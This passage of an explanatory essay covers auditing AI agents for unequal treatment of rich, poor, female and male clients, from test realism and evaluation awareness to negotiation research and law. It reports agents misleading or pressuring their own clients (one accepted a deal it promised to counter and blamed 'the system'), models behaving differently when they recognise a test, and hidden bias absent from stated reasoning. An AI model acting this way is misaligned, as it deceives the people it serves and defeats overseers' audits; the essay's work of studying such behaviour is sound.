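When runs are easy to add, an experimenter may also be tempted to keep going until the result looks significant. Checking the results at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to about 14 percent. *Preregistration*, which means publishing the analysis plan in advance, as Born and colleagues did, guards against this if the plan fixes the number of runs.

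Without preregistration, even an innocent change to the analysis can matter. Young and Matthews, who did not preregister their study, disclose that one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses, although the data behind it had not changed. Their program estimated p-values from random draws, and adding another model had altered the draws. They fixed the program and recorded the change, but a less careful researcher could have kept whichever number looked better.

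### One model or many employers

Even a flawless experiment on one model measures only that model. By contrast, the best recent study of employers covered 108 large companies. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 fictitious applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at those companies. They combined first and last names into about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender, published their analysis plan in advance, and accounted for clustering by job.

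Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names, and this gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies. On average, employers contacted women and men equally often, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. If Kline and colleagues had sent every application to one company, they could have measured a bias towards either gender precisely and wrongly concluded that employers in general shared it.

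They also had to separate real variation between companies from noise, because gaps estimated from limited data always look more spread out than they are. Their correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. It would work equally well for an agent tested on many tasks. If the wealth gaps on 20 tasks have a standard deviation of $130 and each has a standard error of $120, the estimated real spread is only

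$$\sqrt{130^2 - 120^2} = 50$$

dollars. Without the correction, an experimenter might conclude that the agent overcharges rich users badly on some tasks and poor users on others.

Kline and colleagues flagged 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. They controlled the false discovery rate at 5 percent, so they expected at least 22 of the 23 to be correctly identified. Researchers could publish a similar list of models. An average over models is less useful, partly because a handful of systems is a small sample and some have far more users than others. A widely used model may bargain for millions of people, so a precise measurement of that model is useful to them even if it reveals nothing about other models.

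## Do results from test prompts carry over to real use?

The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had real vacancies and did not know that anyone was testing them. Most experiments on language models use invented requests, such as a made-up user asking for a flight to Chicago that no one will take, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

A model responds only to the text it receives, so the low stakes of a test can't affect it directly. It would treat a test and a real task alike if both supplied exactly the same text to the same system. Results may not carry over when the text or the surrounding software differs. A test prompt may be recognizable as a test or lack details that real tasks contain, and a commercial product may add instructions and memories that the experimenter can't see.

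### Real requests with the name changed

The largest test on real requests is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024 and had models answer them again for users with different names. The name appeared either in Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes ("My name is Ashley"), or in Memory, which stores facts from earlier chats. The researchers used only the first message of each chat, because what a user writes next depends on the reply.

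GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without knowing which name had produced which answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Some pairs fit a stereotype by chance. For example, "ECE" in a request for projects could mean education or engineering, and a model might choose either for anyone. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate at which pairs fit the stereotype in reverse.

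In a random sample of chats, the remaining rate for gender was below 0.1 percent for all six models. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2 percent, while the newer models stayed below 1 percent on all 66 task types. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

A rate of 0.1 percent can still affect many people. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats, so up to 150,000 of every billion chats could be affected. The low rate is also weak evidence about prices or pay. The random sample includes many requests where a name hardly matters, such as arithmetic, and the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore minor differences. GPT-4o probably would not have labeled an $800 difference between two salary figures a harmful stereotype, although that is about the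 size of the gap in ChatGPT's salary advice in 2024.

Outsiders can't check the main figures because the requests can't be shared for privacy reasons. OpenAI published the text that introduces Custom Instructions to its models, so others can imitate that part of the experiment, but they can't fully reproduce Memory. This matters because GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high with Memory as with Custom Instructions. Human raters checked GPT-4o's judgements only on public chats. Their ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4o's for gender (0.86), but much less for some racial comparisons (0.34 for Hispanic and White names).

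### Adding a real company to the prompt

A test prompt that is too simple can also hide a gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With short prompts, racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, copied from its public careers page.

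With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, gaps reached about 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but removing those statements made little difference.

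Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. No model mentioned race or gender in the reasoning that the researchers examined, including the reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the bias.

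Some of these changes could come from a shift in the model's overall acceptance rate, even if its bias stays the same. Suppose a model scores one group 0.3 standard deviations higher than another on average. If it accepts about half of all applicants, the groups' acceptance rates differ by 12 points. If it accepts 98 percent, they differ by only 1.5 points. Realistic details that make a model more selective could therefore expose a bias that was already there.

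These models were judging applicants rather than serving clients, and the prompts were still simpler than real hiring. Most lacked a detailed job description. Even so, the results suggest that a near-zero gap in a short prompt may not persist in a longer one. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) raises the same concern about stereotype tests and varies the place, year, style and audience to see whether the results hold. For the hatchback agent, a more realistic test would add the dealer's full listing, earlier emails and the instructions of a real buying service, while still changing only the client's income.

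### When the client is present

In most negotiation experiments, the agent gets its instructions and then works without further input. A real client may ask for updates, change the plan or reject a deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* compares the two situations in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models.

When the client was absent, the agent's prompt contained the client's preferences. When the client was present, the agent had to ask for those preferences, could consult the client at any point, and needed the client's approval for the final deal. GPT-5.6 Terra played the client. The researchers also tried a passive client, who replied only with messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and one who became passive after the opening discussion.

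| Client | Change in payout, compared with an absent client | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its own client |
|---|---|---|
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

Clients earned more by giving the agent useful information, but the agent sometimes misled even a passive client. In one run, the agent told the client it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured an active client in 50 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 percent. An active client made agents more likely to mislead the other side (5.5 percent of runs, up from 2.6) and to present a flexible preference as a firm limit (17 percent, up from 3). The misconduct was not measurably related to payouts.

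The results behind these averages differed widely between games. An active client raised payouts by 36 percent in a simple game about the price of one item, but by only 1.4 percent in a used-car sale. The clients were also simulated, and real people may be less attentive or less clear about what they want.

An audit without an active client can still measure the right gap. If taking part saves rich and poor clients $200 each on the hatchback, the rich one still pays $400 more. The gap changes only if taking part helps one kind of client more than the other, which the experiment didn't test. An experimenter could test this by running the rich and poor versions with and without a client who follows a fixed script. Without the script, a language model playing a rich client might bargain less over the price, and the results would then reflect its behaviour as well as the agent's.

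Such an audit should also check what the agent tells its client. An agent could get the same price for everyone but misreport offers to poor clients more often, and an experimenter who recorded only prices would miss this.

### Can the model tell that it's a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) compares it to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know they are being observed. An agent that recognises a principal swap might treat people more equally, as employers tend to when they spot a résumé experiment.

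The most capable models can often recognise tests, though estimates of how often depend on the method. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of models could change depending on which model wrote the examples of ordinary use. They also found that a question that worked well for drawing out one model's awareness of being tested could do little better than chance on another.

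A model's measured bias can change considerably when the model recognises a test. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and most models' estimates shifted towards that side. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was an evaluation, the bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

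Betley and colleagues conclude that the original bias was probably not a reaction to a suspected test, because announcing the test would then have made no difference. Most models also rarely mentioned a test in their reasoning, though Kimi and Qwen models did fairly often. But the announcement may have worked partly as an instruction to be careful, so a model's own unspoken suspicion could have a weaker effect.

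Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested without changing the prompt, by altering the internal activity associated with recognising tests. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening this awareness reduced a measure of self-preservation in a Llama-based model from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. Suppressing it left the measure nearly unchanged, which suggests that it had not been distorting the original result.

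Abdelnabi and Salem used a similar technique on three models and measured how often the models carried out harmful requests. The effect varied with the model and the task. Suppressing awareness of being tested doubled how often Qwen3 complied on realistic tasks, but strengthening that awareness made some models more compliant. This may be because models are less likely to refuse when they treat a scenario as fictional.

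None of these experiments compared how models treat different groups of people, so the effect of test awareness on a principal swap is unknown, but it could be substantial. If the hatchback agent recognised the test in 30 percent of runs and got both clients the same price in those runs, a true gap of $400 would appear as 0.7 × 400 = $280. Awareness could also create a false gap. Suppose the $400,000 income makes the prompt look more contrived, so the agent recognises the test in 40 percent of the rich client's runs and 10 percent of the poor client's. If recognising the test leads it to get either client a price $200 lower, the rich client will pay (0.4 − 0.1) × 200 = $60 less on average, even though the agent would treat both alike in real use.

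An experimenter can adapt Betley and colleagues' check by telling the agent in half of the runs that it is being tested. If the gap is smaller in those runs, knowing about the test probably affects the agent's behaviour, and the other runs are the better guide to real use. If the gap stays the same, either knowing has no effect or the agent had already recognised the test without being told.

### The model and the product

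Researchers usually access a model through its API, the interface for software developers, which lets them choose the model and send thousands of requests. Most consumers use an app, which may add hidden instructions, memory, web search and filters.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than its GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8 to 93.9 percent). The API lead amounts to fewer than three of the 200 questions, so this reversal is weak evidence about which model is more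 biased.

Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to the API requests reduced the average absolute difference only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers could not confirm that the app and the API were running exactly the same model, which might explain part of the remaining difference. They had also switched off memory, the feature most likely to give a chatbot information about who its user is.

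In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested chatbots in people's own accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and had them paste in the same questions. When asked for companies, the chatbots recommended Tesla 93 percent of the time through the API, compared with 35 percent in the users' accounts. This difference shows how much the answers varied, but not that any group got worse ones.

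The researchers also tried to imitate personal accounts through the API. Adding a short description of the user often made the recommendations more varied than in real accounts. A profile in the prompt may therefore exaggerate how strongly a product responds to its user. The wealth gap in flight recommendations was also larger with a profile than with a full inbox.

Shopping advice differs between apps and APIs too. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, submitted 117 product questions written by real users. For the same question, ChatGPT and its API shared on average only 12.0 percent of the source websites they displayed, and Gemini and its API shared 14.8 percent. Some of this difference is chance, since even the same app often recommended different products when asked again. The researchers also had to guess which model ChatGPT was using, because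 the app doesn't show this to logged-out users.

Testing the product itself avoids these uncertainties. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They found that it was more likely to give poor answers to questions written in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors made the problem worse. They warn that a chatbot rebuilt for faster testing may give different results from the real one.

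The main drawback is speed. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and they note that companies' terms of service may forbid automated testing. At that pace, detecting the $400 hatchback gap would take almost four days (about 440 purchases, with ten messages each). Detecting a $100 gap would take about two months (7,060 purchases). An experimenter could therefore measure small gaps through the API and use the product to check whether the large ones appear there too.

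### Why findings expire

A result for one model may not apply to its replacement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave the same résumé test to fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) chose applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. GPT-4o mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women.

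The audit shows that a company can replace a model with one that has the opposite bias. Of two Meta models released four months apart, the smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger had no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023, so the audit can't show that all models of that time favoured White men.

The audit suggests that changes in the later stages of training may have caused the reversal. These stages can have a large effect. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well, and found that harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. Human employers seem to change more slowly. The résumé studies by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues appeared 18 years apart and found bias in the same direction.

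*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies often update models without announcing it, so a named model can change between one test and the next. Users may therefore not know when a finding no longer applies. Every result, including a reassuring one, needs a date and, where possible, an exact model version, because an update can introduce a gap as well as remove one.

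Repeating a principal swap on each new version of an agent takes little work once the prompts and the analysis exist. Using the same prompts every time makes the results comparable, but published prompts may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise the test. Keeping some prompts private and comparing the gaps on the private and published sets would help to reveal this.

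## When is it wrong to serve two principals differently?

A gap in results shows that an agent treats two kinds of people differently. Calling this discrimination or disloyalty also requires an argument about what the agent owes each of them. Several standards for what it owes them are reasonable, and they conflict mainly when the user leaves a choice to the agent.

### Four standards and a business-class seat

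Suppose a wealthy user tells an agent, "I have a meeting in Chicago." The agent has read the user's tax return and recommends a $601 business-class seat. It recommends a $91 economy seat to a poor user who sends the same message. In another version, both users ask for the cheapest flight, and the agent still recommends the $601 seat to the wealthy user and the $91 seat to the poor user. The table shows whether the recommendation to the wealthy user is acceptable under each standard.

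| Standard | No stated preference | After asking for the cheapest flight |
|---|---|---|
| Identical treatment | No | No |
| Equal surplus, as a share of the best available | Only if the upgrade is worth more than $510 to the user | Almost certainly not |
| Fidelity to stated instructions | Yes | No |
| Fidelity to what the user would want on reflection | Depends on the user | Only if the cheapest flight has a serious drawback |

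Identical treatment is the easiest standard to test, because the experimenter doesn't need to know what anyone wants. But it gives some odd results. An agent that recommended the $601 seat to everybody would pass, while one that warned only poor users about a fare that would overdraw their accounts would fail.

Surplus reflects what people want, but somebody has to estimate it. Suppose both users value the trip at $250 in economy, while in business class the rich user values it at $800 and the poor user at $350. Each would gain $159 from an economy seat. A business-class seat would leave the rich user $199 better off and the poor user $251 worse off. Giving them equal surplus would mean booking both in economy, which would leave the rich user $40 worse off than in business class without helping the poor user. It makes more sense to give each user the same share of the best deal available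 to them, as measured by Liu's normalised surplus. The rich user scores 1 on that measure in business class and 0.8 in economy.

This result depends entirely on the assumed $800. The upgrade costs $510, so it is a good purchase only for someone who values it at more than that. A tax return showing that a person could afford the upgrade is weak evidence that they want it, and a request for the cheapest flight is much stronger evidence that they don't.

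If the agent only has to follow instructions, it may recommend either seat to someone who simply has a meeting in Chicago. Under this standard, it matters where a gap arises. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on this than Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Claude's overall gap on flights was larger.

Instructions are often incomplete, so what the user would want on reflection also matters. If the $91 flight lands after the meeting, a good agent points this out before booking. But an agent could use the same standard to excuse almost any upsell, for example by assuming that a rich user would be glad of more legroom. One safeguard is to ask whether the user would accept the agent's reason. Few people would accept "I ignored your request because you have large capital gains". When the agent can't tell what the user would want, it can show both seats and ask.

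A higher price for the same thing is hard to defend under any of these standards. Priyanshu and colleagues distinguish between steering wealthy users to better options and steering them to more expensive options of the same quality. Someone who pays $601 for business class gets a better seat, whereas the rich hatchback buyer got nothing for the extra $400.

Priyanshu and colleagues also raise an objection that doesn't depend on price, based on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy which holds that the use of personal information should fit the setting in which the person shared it. In their view, an agent that reads an email about a retirement account and uses it to choose a flight breaches this norm even if the user benefits. This standard may be too strict for an assistant whose users connect their inbox so that it can use what it finds, but the objection is still a good reason to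 let users decide which information the agent may use for which task.

### Prejudice, prediction and a model with no purse

Economists distinguish two main kinds of discrimination. In *taste-based discrimination*, which Gary Becker modelled in 1957, people dislike dealing with a group and will give up money to avoid it, like a dealer who turns away profitable customers. In *statistical discrimination*, people who lack information about an individual rely on their beliefs about that person's group. Ayres and Siegelman leaned towards the statistical explanation for the car prices they studied, because a dealer who expects a group to accept higher prices can profit by quoting them.

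Neither theory fits a language model neatly, because a model has no money of its own. It can't sacrifice profit to indulge a prejudice or earn more by guessing well. When it overpays for a hatchback, the client loses the money. Priyanshu and colleagues treat the agent as something that turns information into recommendations, without assuming it has intentions.

Statistical discrimination describes how a model might fill in missing facts about a client, since it has learned from text in which rich people fly business class and women earn less than men. Guessing that a rich client prefers comfort could help the agent choose a flight. But if the agent is buying a hatchback, a guess that the client would pay more would help the seller and gives the agent no reason to pay more. An agent that raises its bid because of that guess is working against its own client.

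The nearest equivalent of taste-based discrimination would be a gap that remains when the agent has every relevant fact about both clients. Even that gap would show only a pattern of behaviour and wouldn't establish dislike. The company behind the agent, however, may well have money at stake. If it earns a commission on each sale and knowingly lets an agent upsell rich users, it profits much as a discriminating dealer would.

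Unequal treatment can also persist because people expect it from others. In *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do*, Tadjfar and Wang (2025) studied job offers to MIT graduates. Women's initial pay packages were about 3 percent smaller than those of men in the same occupation at the same employer. Base salaries were equal, so the gap came from extras such as signing bonuses and equity. Women negotiated as often as men and won similar percentage increases, so negotiation didn't close the gap.

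Tadjfar and Wang then had 480 recruiters guess the offers made to candidates whose résumés differed only in the gender of the name. The recruiters predicted that women would be offered 4 percent less in extras but the same salary. In the economists' model, if a few firms underpay women, every firm can end up doing so, because each expects women's competing offers to be lower. A language model that had learned this pattern could accurately tell women to expect less equity. But if many women asked for less because of that advice, it would help keep the prediction accurate.

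### The penalty for asking

Salary advice is the hardest case. Most of the models that researchers have tested suggest lower figures to women than to men. This could be bias, but it could also be sensible advice, because employers may react differently to a woman and a man who ask for the same salary.

*Social incentives for gender differences in the propensity to initiate negotiations* (Bowles, Babcock and Lai, 2007) provides the best-known evidence of such a bias. In its first three experiments, participants played a manager assessing a job candidate who either asked for better pay or did not. The candidate was an applicant for a summer internship in the first experiment, and an employee who already had an offer of a management post in the other two. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to hire the applicant or how willing they were to work with the employee.

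| Material and evaluators | Man who didn't ask | Man who asked | Woman who didn't ask | Woman who asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview notes, 119 students | 5.94 | 5.26 | 6.19 | 4.63 |
| Interview transcript, 236 adults | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.94 | 2.80 |
| Video, 95 men | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.85 | 3.43 |
| Video, 152 women | 4.49 | 3.09 | 4.53 | 3.68 |

When evaluators read written material, both men and women penalised female candidates much more than male candidates for asking. When they watched videos, male evaluators significantly penalised only the women who asked, while female evaluators penalised both sexes. In the fourth experiment, 341 people imagined being the candidate. Women were less inclined than men to ask a male manager for more, but there was no such difference with a female manager.

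These results offer only limited support for what the models do. Bowles and colleagues compared asking with not asking, not requests for different amounts. The results might justify advising women not to negotiate at all with certain managers, but they don't show that asking for $5,000 less avoids the penalty. Evaluators also penalized women no more for a more assertive request than for a simple one. In the transcript experiment, women who asked received nearly the same rating as men who asked. The women's penalty was larger mainly because evaluators rated women who accepted the offer without comment higher than men who did.

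Some newer evidence supports caution. *Having More Power at the Bargaining Table Helps Women*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a study of more than 2,500 people who negotiated a hypothetical job offer, in which women with strong alternatives suffered for seeming too assertive. Columbia Business School describes another simulation, in which 395 people bargained over a salary with a computer that played the employer. Nine percent of women ended without a deal, compared with 19 percent of men. That study bears more directly on how much to ask for, since a high demand can lose a job that a modest one would have secured.

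### Bargaining for somebody else

If women hold back because they fear a bad reaction, they might bargain harder for someone else. Amanatullah and Morris tested this in *Negotiating gender roles* (2010) with a simulated salary negotiation. According to Columbia Business School's *Role of Gender in Workplace Negotiations* (2011), participants believed they were bargaining with a person, but a computer program played the employer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to negotiate for themselves or for a colleague.

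New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why Women Don't Ask For More Money* (2014) reports that women who negotiated for themselves asked for an average of $7,000 less than men, but women who represented someone else asked for as much as men did. Men bargained the same way in both roles. The women had not aimed for lower salaries beforehand, and their expectation of a backlash statistically accounted for the pattern.

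The difference between the two roles did not appear in a close replication by Mazei, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining gender differences in negotiation*. They recruited 517 people, and the study's supplement, *Gender Differences in Negotiation*, gives the opening requests of those who passed the attention checks:

| Negotiating for | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | $54,536 | $58,062 | $3,526 |
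| A friend | $53,378 | $56,571 | $3,193 |

The difference between women's and men's salary requests was only $332 smaller when they represented a friend (the figures in the table are rounded). The standard error is about $1,460, so the true reduction is unlikely to be more than about $3,200. This is hard to reconcile with the original result, in which a $7,000 difference disappeared. The replication did support the other half of the theory. Women expected negative reactions at lower salaries than men did, and this helped explain their lower requests.

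The original result was encouraging for AI agents, because they always bargain for somebody else. But both studies varied the negotiator's gender, while a principal swap varies the client's. The supplement includes a rough human version of that swap. Of the people who represented a friend, 110 pictured a woman, 73 a man and 71 a friend of no particular gender. The friend's gender had no significant effect on the opening request, but this is weak evidence because the participants chose whom to picture and the groups were small.

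### Should an agent advise women to be cautious?

The argument for caution is that an agent should serve its client in the world as it is. If employers punish women for asking, identical advice could leave a woman worse off than a man, and an agent that ignored this would be putting a principle ahead of her interests. The surplus standard could even require different advice.

Whether caution pays depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a woman has an offer of $100,000 and her next-best job pays $90,000. In an earlier study cited by Bowles and colleagues, graduates who negotiated gained 7.4 percent on average. If asking would either get her $107,400 or cost her the offer, it pays on average as long as the chance of losing the offer is below

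$$\frac{107{,}400 - 100{,}000}{107{,}400 - 90{,}000} \approx 43\%$$

The calculation leaves out the harm that a bad first impression could do at work, which is closer to what Bowles and colleagues measured. Still, an adviser would need to believe this risk was large before recommending silence on financial grounds.

Critics of cautious advice reply that it perpetuates the pay gap. *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) provides the best evidence for this. It studied more than 110,000 candidates on Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers. Candidates state the salary they want, and companies then bid for them. Women asked for 2.9 percent less than men with comparable résumés and got bids 2.2 percent lower. The difference in requested salaries explained the whole gap in bids.

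In mid-2018, the site began to fill in the salary box for software engineers in San Francisco with the median bid for similar candidates. The gender gaps in requests, bids and final offers fell to zero, and women received no fewer bids or final offers than before. Roussille concludes that women had probably underestimated the market rate. This is strong evidence against lowering a woman's target for her own protection, at least where everyone has to name a figure. It is weaker evidence about face-to-face requests for a better offer, which Bowles and colleagues tested.

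Better advice may also help less when the employer makes the first salary offer. The MIT women negotiated as well as the men but ended up with lower pay, and Tadjfar and Wang argue that changes in workers' behaviour can't close such a gap.

The belief that women avoid negotiating may be out of date. Kray, Kennedy and Lee (2024), in *Now, Women Do Ask*, surveyed 1,435 MBA students and 1,939 graduates of one American business school and found that women reported negotiating their salaries more often than men did. They warn that research on backlash could be used to justify "protecting" women from negotiations. According to WIA Report's *Are Women Better Negotiators Than Men?* (2026), people prefer negotiating with women even when the economic results are the same. That also makes it risky to assume that every employer will resent a woman who bargains. But the finding concerns trust and rapport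 rather than reactions to a request for higher pay, so it doesn't refute the penalty.

Another reply is that the agent should disclose its reason and let the user decide. It could give women and men the same market range, then explain that some experiments have found a penalty for women who ask for more, and that the penalty varies with the situation. A woman who needs this particular job might choose to make a more modest request than one with two other offers. In laboratory experiments summarised by Kray and colleagues, women were good at judging which negotiations were worth entering, which supports leaving the choice to them.

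Disclosure could also lead women to ask for less, even where the risk of backlash is small. In the replication, women who expected a backlash at lower salaries made lower requests. Putting the market figure before the warning might limit this effect. Researchers could test the warning's effect by randomly showing it to some job seekers and comparing what they ask for. But the user can question a warning, whereas if the agent silently lowers her target, she doesn't know there was a decision to make.

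### What the law covers

Most of the relevant law concerns sellers, lenders and employers, and legislators wrote much of it before personal AI agents existed. In the European Union, a 2000 directive forbids discrimination by race in supplying goods and services to the public, and a 2004 directive does the same for sex. A company that offers an AI agent is supplying a service, so a woman might have a claim against the company if its agent bargains less hard for her than for men. The 2004 directive excludes employment matters, so it may not apply to salary advice. Neither directive forbids discrimination by wealth.

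In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by traits such as race, sex and marital status. Its regulations have also covered companies that regularly refer applicants to lenders. An agent that only negotiates the price of a car is outside the act, but one that also arranges the loan might be covered. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employers and employment agencies. A chatbot that tells a woman to ask for less pay is not her employer, but a service that also finds jobs for its users could count as an employment agency.

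Rules on personalised pricing don't fit the flight recommendations well. EU consumer law requires online traders to tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, and New York has required a similar notice since November 2025. In the flight experiment, the same seat had the same price for every user, and only the agent's choice of seats differed.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published preliminary findings on *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data such as location, browsing history and mouse movements to set individual prices. Priyanshu and colleagues call their result "agent surveillance pricing" by analogy, but the commission was studying tools for sellers, and its study created no new rules. The commission's general power to act against deceptive practices may be more useful against biased agents. A company that advertises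 an agent as finding the lowest fare could be misleading its customers if the agent steers rich users away from that fare, whether or not the law protects wealth as a trait.

Agency law imposes duties of loyalty and candour on agents, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents. A user seeking a remedy under agency law would therefore have to show that the company behind the software owed those duties, which may depend on what the company promised.
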